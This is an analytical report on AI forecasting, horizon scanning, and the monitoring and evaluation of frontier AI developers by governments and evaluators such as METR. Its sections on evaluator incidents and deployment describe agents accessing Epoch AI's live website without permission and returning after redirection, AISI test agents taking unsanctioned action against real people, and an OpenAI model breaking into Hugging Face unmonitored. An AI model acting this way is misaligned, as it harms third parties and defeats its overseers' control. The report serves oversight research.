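In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are known. AI did much better than most participants expected on three standard tests of language models and on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%. For a gold-level olympiad performance by 2025, superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

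The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't cautious about everything. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of the group's forecasts was substantially more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

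The second set covers a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, mostly early-career and recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
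| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 47% too low |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | About three times too high |

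This group did far better on benchmarks than the 2022 participants, though a one-year forecast is easier than a three-year one. Its forecasts of events outside the benchmarks were less accurate. Forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did. Many had correctly doubted that models would invent new threats but had underestimated how much models could help non-experts. Nobody could score the question about persuasion because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025, and an outsider who relied on OpenAI's persuasion rating would have lost that measure too.

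Some of the revenue error came from an outdated starting point. The survey gave a total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true year-end figure was about $6.4 billion. Even from the right figure, the two- to threefold growth that many respondents assumed would have given at most $19 billion.

A stale baseline may also have affected a more recent survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress that the panel expected in eight months had arrived in less than three weeks, from a model that AISI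 had already tested in April.

The median expert expected models to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. METR's November update gave a 50% horizon of a working week, which implies an 80% horizon of roughly seven to ten hours at the usual ratio between the two. Models have therefore probably approached or passed eight hours years before the panel expected.

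The panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence is much more distant. The institute defined this as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, experts put it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047. The same people underestimated near-term progress, but that is a weak reason to expect it sooner. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risk, so we can't use the near-term errors to judge whose distant forecast to trust. Those errors are a stronger reason to distrust plans that depend on an accurate near-term forecast.

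### Using AI to do the scanning

Many professional scanners already use AI. The World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) describes a survey in which 60 to 69% of foresight practitioners used it for early research, such as collecting and grouping signals. They found it good at gathering and summarising but didn't trust its judgement. In appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), an online outlook for decision-makers, AI collects and interprets the signals, experts review the results, and a disclaimer warns that the system may miss or misread developments.

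Schmidt and colleagues tested a tool called AIDOC for the filtering step. A person marks at least three relevant documents, and AIDOC sorts the rest by how similar their text is to that of the marked ones. The person reads from the top, marks more, and sorts again. In simulations, readers could find 95% of the relevant documents while reading about 65% fewer documents overall, or about 700 in a scan of 2,000.

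That saving is theoretical because it depends on stopping at 95%, and a real reader doesn't know when they have reached that point. With an existing algorithm for deciding when to stop, the saving fell to 20%, leaving 1,600 documents to read. A more basic problem is that a tool that looks for documents like those already marked is likely to put unfamiliar developments near the bottom of the list, and finding those is the reason for scanning. Reading a random sample from the bottom would check for this with little extra reading.

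Finding the signals is harder than sorting documents. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BackTrend*, tested whether AI systems could do it by working backwards from 25 AI topics that were well established by 2024. For each topic they looked for research directions that had started small and later grew. They measured a direction's frequency in each year:

f = n / N

where N is the number of papers on the topic and n is the number that support the direction, leaving out surveys. To qualify, a direction had to start from a low base, grow without collapsing, and reach a frequency in 2024 at least 1.2 times its earlier peak. One that peaked at 10 papers in 1,000 by 2023 would need at least 12 in 1,000 in 2024. For 2024, Zhou and colleagues counted papers that cited the direction's early work instead of searching for its name, because researchers often rename an idea as it matures. Human scanners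 could use the same trick.

Even with hindsight, the statistical rules let through a lot of noise. Two researchers checked the 125 candidates that passed and kept 66 as signals. Seven of the 25 topics had no signals.

The AI systems then had to name the signals for each topic using only evidence from before 2024. The best system scored 10.1% on F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of the true signals it finds. A system that gave ten answers, one of them correct, for a topic with ten signals would score 10%. Wrong answers were typically plausible but too broad, or about a neighbouring subject. Searching more helped only up to a point.

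This test was easier than real scanning in one way, because the systems had information about which topics would become important. It was also harsher, because a sensible answer counted as wrong if it wasn't on the list of 66. The list depends on published papers, so the test can't show whether AI would detect a signal in job advertisements or on a forum.

AI does much better when someone else supplies the question. *ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. In October 2025 the best language model still trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models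 have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026. The comparison has become less reliable, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Still, a scanning team could reasonably use AI to put a probability on a signal that a person had found, and check it against a human panel's estimate.

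### Lists that nobody acts on

Critics often complain that horizon scanning produces long lists that officials file and forget. Such a list can be mostly noise even when the scanners are good. If 10 of 1,000 possible signals will matter, a filter that keeps 8 of those 10 and wrongly keeps 5% of the others produces a list of about 58. Only about one in seven of these is worth acting on, and nobody knows which, so an official who ignores any given item is usually right to do so.

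A stricter filter would shorten the list but lose more of the signals that matter. Making each item quick to deal with helps more. A team could send its owners no more than five items a quarter, each with a sign that would make it urgent and a date when it will be dropped if the sign hasn't appeared. An official could have read the chain-of-thought item from 2022 in a few minutes and kept it up to date with a search every few months.

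The request should also be clear. In interviews by Mengesha and colleagues, people who work on AI risk consistently wanted to know which harms were growing and which were relevant to their own work. Their incident framework therefore pairs each category of harm with a suggested response: urgent investigation and possibly regulation for an "escalating" harm, protection of the people still exposed for a "concentrating" one, and possibly nothing new for a "receding" one. Analysts are also told to abstain when the evidence is too thin, which keeps guesses off the list.

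Scenarios can help officials use a signal before anyone is sure it is right. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes several futures that differ in, for example, how fast AI improves, how few companies control it and whether it stays controllable. The scenarios leave out any new British policy so that officials can test their own proposals against each scenario. If a proposal fails in one scenario, a signal pointing towards that scenario is a reason to revise the proposal.

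Looking for new developments works only if someone is responsible for acting on what is found. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave most responsibility for AI risks to developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and rated users and the public as most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which responsibility shared among many actors ends up belonging to none of them. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, while a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce led wider work. Britain could run into the same problem, because a warning about a new kind of agent could plausibly go to any of the three. If CETaS gets its standing assessment function, each warning should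 go to one named official who has a deadline for replying.

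## Who does the monitoring and how findings are shared

An AI company's staff know far more about its models than anyone else, and they have the most to lose from bad news. Outsiders have to ask them for information, compel them by law to provide it, or rely on what outsiders can observe themselves.

| Who | What they can see | Powers | Whom they depend on | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
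| Developers | Their own models, training runs and logs | Can stop a run or close an account | Investors and customers | What they choose, plus what the law requires |
| Independent evaluators | What developers let them see, and public traces | Only publicity | Developers for access; donors or clients for money | Reports, sometimes redacted |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Many companies' models, some before release | Access by agreement | Ministers and developers | Trends and selected tests |
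| CAISSI, at NIST in the US | Models that developers submit, and open-weight ones | Access by agreement | The White House, Congress and developers | Guidance and some tests |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models it asks for | Can demand information, test models and fine developers | The European Commission | Guidance; little about individual cases |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign laboratories, smuggling and cyberattacks | Secret collection | Heads of government | Very little |
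| Chinese regulators | Models for public use in China | Can block a public launch | The Communist Party leadership | Lists of registered services |

### Government bodies

AISI gets models before release because companies agree to provide them. In return, it offers free testing by people who know what attackers are trying to do. But because AISI wants access to future models, it has a reason to soften its criticism of those it has already tested. AISI may have good scientific reasons for publishing trends rather than ranking companies, but this choice also benefits the companies.

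The American equivalent opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and has since become CAISSI. Two name changes in three years suggest that its priorities closely follow the White House's. The centre is part of NIST, which writes standards but has no power to enforce them, so it also needs developers' consent to test their unreleased models. It can test open-weight models without permission, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

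The EU AI Office has much stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model that seems to pose a concrete risk across the EU. The alert gives the office grounds for an evaluation, but the panel can't order one. Officials also can't request test results for a model they have never heard of. The office's authority over a model that an American company uses only internally is doubtful, because the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market.

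Intelligence agencies can monitor developers who would never consent to it. They are the most likely to find a secret training run abroad, or the smuggled chips used for it. But they publish so little that outside experts can't correct their mistakes, and they have little reason to study ordinary failures such as a chatbot's bad medical advice.

In China, a company has to assess its model's safety and register with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers a generative AI service to the public. Neither AISI nor CAISI has that control over launches. However, much of the assessment concerns politically forbidden content. CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, runs its own tests of models, and the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links universities and state-backed laboratories, represents the country in talks with foreign institutes. Concordia AI, a social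 enterprise in Beijing that publishes risk assessments of Chinese and foreign models, is the closest equivalent to METR. It works mostly with publicly available models, and it has to avoid alienating the government.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, the pledge does not specify who chooses the evaluators, what they may read or whether they may publish. Stan reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it does not appear to be legally binding. Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies that did not sign, according to an earlier article that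 Stan links to.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that he had met the companies' leaders shortly before. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

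The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are running a working group on the accord, while Michael builds the system for incident reports. The force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will slightly more than double during the 120 days.

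*Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) observed that Trump had not said what powers the force would have. Its members have their own powers, though, since Clayton oversees agencies that can spy on foreign developers and Ferguson's commission can subpoena American ones. If the agencies share what they learn, the force could become well informed without any new law.

Its mandate is a bigger problem. Trump wants the force to help America lead in AI and also to protect the public, and a finding that serves one aim may hurt the other. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly promoted nuclear power while regulating its safety, until Congress split it up in 1974 after years of complaints that it put promotion first.

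### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times, with increasing access. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied partly on a staff survey, in which METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that mattered because the survey was small. METR thought that the survey was weak evidence about overall risk even without the error, and that the report did not support its conclusion. It agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

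The next review was about misalignment. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing goals of their own was low as of July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of that report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

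The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples made Anthropic's monitoring of its own models look weaker than it did in the published evidence. Someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured and had no way to find out. Because of the review, readers now know that the monitoring is weaker than it looked, but they can't tell how much weaker without seeing the examples.

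Anthropic had the right to veto this review or cut any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic cut nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but reviewers who know a company can block publication may be more careful from the first draft, and readers could not tell this from a redaction statement.

In mid-October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team has six members, that Anthropic gave them company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

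On 5 November METR published two documents based on months of deeper access to Anthropic. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and talked to researchers who could explain them. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Most of the METR team estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had sped up about twofold, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

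This access also let METR compare what Anthropic said in private with what it said in public. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be above it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording wasn't false, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

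Small differences like this can decide whether a company has reached its own warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. Outside review is especially important when a company both changes a threshold and judges whether it has crossed it.

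Outsiders can rarely learn for themselves when a model became available to most of a company's employees. By the time the public hears of a model, it may have been helping to build its successor for months. METR (2026) told its supporters in June that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual reviews of one model at its public release.

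### What redaction hides

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say where they depended on hidden evidence, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

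Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought the details were too sensitive to publish. This concern has some merit, since any developer could use published methods for speeding up AI research. But the best evidence of how much a company has sped up is often a description of what sped it up, so a rule against publishing such descriptions will tend to remove the most useful evidence.

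Redaction did much less damage in an earlier project, in which METR assessed the risk of AI agents operating out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. This may be because evidence about a company's safeguards is less valuable to competitors than evidence about its research methods.

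Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. If an evaluator investigates a company and publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was thorough or merely friendly. Cotra works at METR, so others could use the standards she proposes to criticise her own employer. She also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of them are too vague to be proved or disproved. She thinks the field first needs much more concrete evidence.

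### Evaluators need watching too

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a private evaluation company, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch AI's live website for answers, without permission from either organisation. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, writes that Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they returned to the real one twice. A gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave contributed to the problem. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data.

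Both organisations published accounts of the events on 13 November, though no law required it. Epoch proposed that evaluators should, at a minimum, get informed consent before testing, monitor actively during the test and report fully afterwards. Active monitoring would have helped most here, because supervision is unreliable when it depends on one person being well enough to work. Agents that can run for days need a monitor that can stop them at any hour and a deputy who knows how to use it.

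Government testers have had the same trouble. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents in a cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had given them internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out the most they could do. According to *Scientific American*, AISI had no purpose-built system for monitoring the test in real time.

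Irregular, another private evaluator, had an incident in one of its test environments. Several of its customers made public disclosures, the first on 30 July, which would have looked like separate incidents with separate causes. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that they all referred to the same underlying problem. Irregular waited to publish it until all the customers concerned had commented, "out of respect for their respective processes". A firm that depends on developers for its income will often feel it has to wait, and the public then hears from the evaluator last.

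Evaluators are also targets for attackers. In March, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both events as near misses and spent more on security. A team with employee-level access to one developer is already a tempting target. If the same team had that access at four developers, one break-in could expose all four developers' secrets.

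### The international bodies

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, brings together the published evidence. More than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries have nominated advisers. It gives governments with very different policies the same summary of the science to start from. It makes no policy recommendations, runs no tests, and can only summarise what has already been published. By November, METR's measurements had far exceeded the 2026 edition's half-hour figure for programming tasks. Shorter updates between editions help keep the report current, but they can't include evidence that developers keep secret.

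The OECD's definition of an AI system has influenced laws including the EU's AI Act, and the organization has also proposed common definitions of incidents and hazards and a common form for reporting them. If Japan and Canada both used the form, an analyst could add up their figures. But governments don't have to adopt it, China isn't an OECD member, and American and European laws already define incidents differently.

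A network of government institutes from countries including Britain, the US, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU's members conducts joint testing. The institutes have run the same tests in several places to find out why results differ, and in one exercise they tested models in ten languages. A single institute would struggle to do this, since few have staff who can judge answers in both Telugu and Swahili. The network has no power to obtain a model. China is not a member, so Western and Chinese testers can't easily learn whether they would get the same result from the same model.

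The newest function is sharing alerts about serious incidents. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share such alerts and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) notes that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the call sets no common risk limits or deadlines. Without a deadline, a signatory could share an alert three months late and still keep its promise.

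Alerts can still be very useful. News of the Hugging Face breach led other developers to search their own logs for similar incidents, and they found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang. A prompt private alert could have started those searches sooner.

Volunteers outside the AI developers also do a small amount of monitoring. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects records of AI agents' activity on the public internet, which doesn't require a developer's permission. In one entry from October, an unidentified agent seems to have searched archives of historical newspapers. Transluce lists both the model and its operator as unknown, so it could not have alerted anyone responsible for the agent even if the agent had been doing something harmful.

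### Why rivals can't simply compare notes

Competition law hinders sharing between developers. Release dates and computing capacity are the kind of information that helps a cartel, even if rivals exchange it for safety reasons. In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

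Cotra reports that developers learn about each other's safety work mainly from public papers and risk reports, because private exchanges are socially and legally difficult. These public documents rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a method. An evaluator that works in several companies could help by publishing, for example, that monitors at two of the four developers it visited missed the same kind of failure. It would have to be careful about passing one company's plans to another, which could make it part of an exchange that the law forbids. Companies would be legally safer if an agency collected the same information under a statute, because they would be obeying an order rather than making an agreement.

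### Private evaluators or public inspectors?

Private evaluators can hire quickly, work across borders and change their methods when a model does something new. Developers may also tell them more, because evaluators such as METR can't fine them. Neely uses history to argue for private evaluators. Insurers paid for Lloyd's Register to inspect ships long before governments did much about ship safety, and in 1894 fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical devices. Regulators later turned some of these private standards into law. He thinks AI is following the same route, and that the Trajectory and Epoch reports did more for evaluation standards in two weeks than any bill before a parliament has.

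The shipping example also shows how long the private stage can last. British owners were still sending out overloaded ships in the 1870s, decades after Lloyd's Register had started inspecting them. Parliament made load lines compulsory in 1876 but let owners decide where to paint them until the 1890s. AI evaluators also lack the insurers' financial motive to inspect carefully, which comes from having to pay when a ship they passed sinks. An evaluator that passes a dangerous model may lose only its reputation.

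Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR discloses this, but Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank can't remove its supervisors.

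Gyges is right about the authority and probably about the staffing. So far, the ties have mattered less than he suggests, since METR has publicly called one Anthropic report inadequate and found an error in another. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But METR depends on Anthropic for the access that makes its reports useful. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

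The main argument for government monitoring is that it can reach developers who don't want to be monitored. The EU AI Office can fine a company that refuses to cooperate, whereas a company that turns METR away risks some bad press. Government inspectors can also handle commercial secrets, with legal penalties if they leak them. But a government may struggle to pay enough to keep experts whom AI laboratories want to hire. It may also soften findings about companies it wants to see win a race with China, or classify the results.

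Accounting offers a way to combine the two. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress left audits to private firms but created a board to inspect the auditors, funded by a levy on listed companies and others. AI developers could likewise fund a public body that approves evaluators, assigns them to companies and reads their unredacted reports. The EU could start with its existing powers, because the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf. Anthropic could still redact the public version of a report like METR's, but a public body with legal powers would have read the full version.

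## Using monitoring to decide on deployment

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its research because one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that another, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

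Getting from a finding to a decision like this takes a threshold, a trigger, someone responsible, an action and a review.

### How OpenAI got from a test to a pause

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also reduce the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

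The trigger, meaning the evidence that starts the response, can be weaker than proof that the model has crossed the threshold. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have Critical abilities and began to require monitoring whenever the model used tools. It announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, some of Astra's work would have gone unmonitored for more than three weeks.

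OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The leaders who decide are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue. It is less clear who does the daily work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

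The action was the pause and the extra monitoring. The review is still under way. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face breach because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had used its estimate of the model's ability to decide whether to monitor it, so a wrong estimate removed the best chance of discovering the mistake. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol models. It estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

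The new system also has a default for when people are unsure. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Many warnings to governments have no such default, so an official who is unsure can leave things as they are.

### Calculating the lead time

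A threshold is useful only if there is time to prepare before a model reaches it. If a capability doubles every D months, its level after t months is the current level × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for t gives the lead time:

lead time = D × log2(threshold / current level)

Suppose a government expects serious attacks on hospitals once agents can complete 32-hour cyber tasks. The best agents can now complete 8-hour tasks, and that length doubles every four months. Going from 8 to 32 hours takes two doublings, or eight months. Hospitals need seven months to replace their vulnerable software, so if they started now, they would finish a month before agents reached 32-hour tasks.

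Small errors can use up that month:

| What is different | Lead time | Result for a seven-month response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 months | Ready a month early |
| The length doubles every 3.6 months | 7.2 months | Ready about six days early |
| The best agents can already do 10-hour tasks | 6.7 months | About nine days late |
| The length doubles every 3 months | 6 months | A month late |
| The 8-hour figure is two months old | 6 months | A month late |
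| It doubles every 3 months and the figure is two months old | 4 months | Three months late |

The 3.6 months in the second row is the most recent reported pace for METR's time horizons. The error in the third row is also realistic, because METR's interval for a single model has run from about 5 to 66 hours.

It is often more useful to turn the formula round and ask at what level preparations should begin:

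alert level = threshold / 2^((response time + age of data) / D)

With fresh data and a four-month doubling time, the hospitals should start when agents reach 9.5-hour tasks. With two-month-old data and a three-month doubling time, they should start when agents reach 4-hour tasks. In this example, a cautious government would already be late, while an optimistic one would think it could wait a few more weeks.

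Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies the same idea. Each critical capability level has an "alert threshold", meant to give warning if a model might reach that level before its next full assessment. Google says it may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if faster progress makes the safety buffer too small.

The right end date depends on who might cause the harm. If the danger comes from a developer's own agents, the hospitals lose whatever time the model spends inside the company before outsiders hear of it. If it comes from criminals using open-weight models, the hospitals gain four to seven months, which is AISI's estimate of how far those models lag. The formula also assumes steady growth, so if the next model can do tasks four times as long, the hospitals lose all eight months as soon as it arrives.

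### Acting on an uncertain alarm

Tests make mistakes in both directions. Suppose 1% of new models have some dangerous ability, and a test detects it in 90% of the models that have it but also raises a false alarm for 5% of those that don't. Most alarms will then be false, as with the horizon scanners' lists, because safe models are so much more common. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is the share of models that are both dangerous and flagged, divided by the share that are flagged:

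(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 15%

A clean result is much more informative, since it leaves only about a 0.1% chance of danger.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which covers the company's duties under Californian and EU law, treats many of OpenAI's tests in this way. Some can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. When a score is high, OpenAI turns to slower evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model. In the example, a second alarm from an equally good test would raise the chance of danger from 15% to 77%, but only if the two tests err independently. If the questions in both tests had leaked into the training data, both would probably give the same false alarm.

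The result also depends heavily on the initial estimate of 1%, which has to come from outside the test. If similar models from other developers have already shown the ability, 10% might be a better estimate, and a single alarm would then mean a 67% chance that the model is dangerous. Landscape monitoring can therefore change what a company should conclude from a test of its own model.

A 15% chance may still be enough to act on. Call the chance of danger p, the cost of acting C, and the loss that acting would prevent L. Acting saves p × L on average, so it is worthwhile if:

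p > C / L

If a delay costs $20 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss, the developer should delay whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. An alarm is enough to justify this delay. If the delay costs $200 million, the threshold is 20%, and the developer should first pay for a second test or choose a cheaper precaution, such as limiting access to customers it knows.

L is the loss that the action would prevent, not the total harm that the model might do. If a delay would prevent only half of that harm, L is half as large. L also depends on other companies' models, because holding back one model prevents much less harm if criminals can use an equally good one.

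### How the three companies' rules differ

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that these policies share an intention to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before safeguards are ready. The policies differ more on what should happen after a model's first test.

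| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retesting | Tests before deployment; reconsiders reports on its most capable models at least every six months | Risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models | Full assessment before a new model's first outside release; repeated for later versions if a gain in ability could undermine the earlier reasoning |
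| Evidence after release | Misuse monitoring, investigations and incidents | Threat intelligence and rewards for finding weaknesses; each report covers changes in safeguards | Monitoring and incidents may lead to a revised safety case |
| Rivals' releases | Would consider releasing a Critical model if a rival already had a similar one (2025) | Will delay if clearly ahead; stricter approval if its argument relies heavily on rivals' risks | Treats rivals' weaker safeguards as a reason why its own release may add little risk |
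| Final decision | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The "appropriate governance function" |

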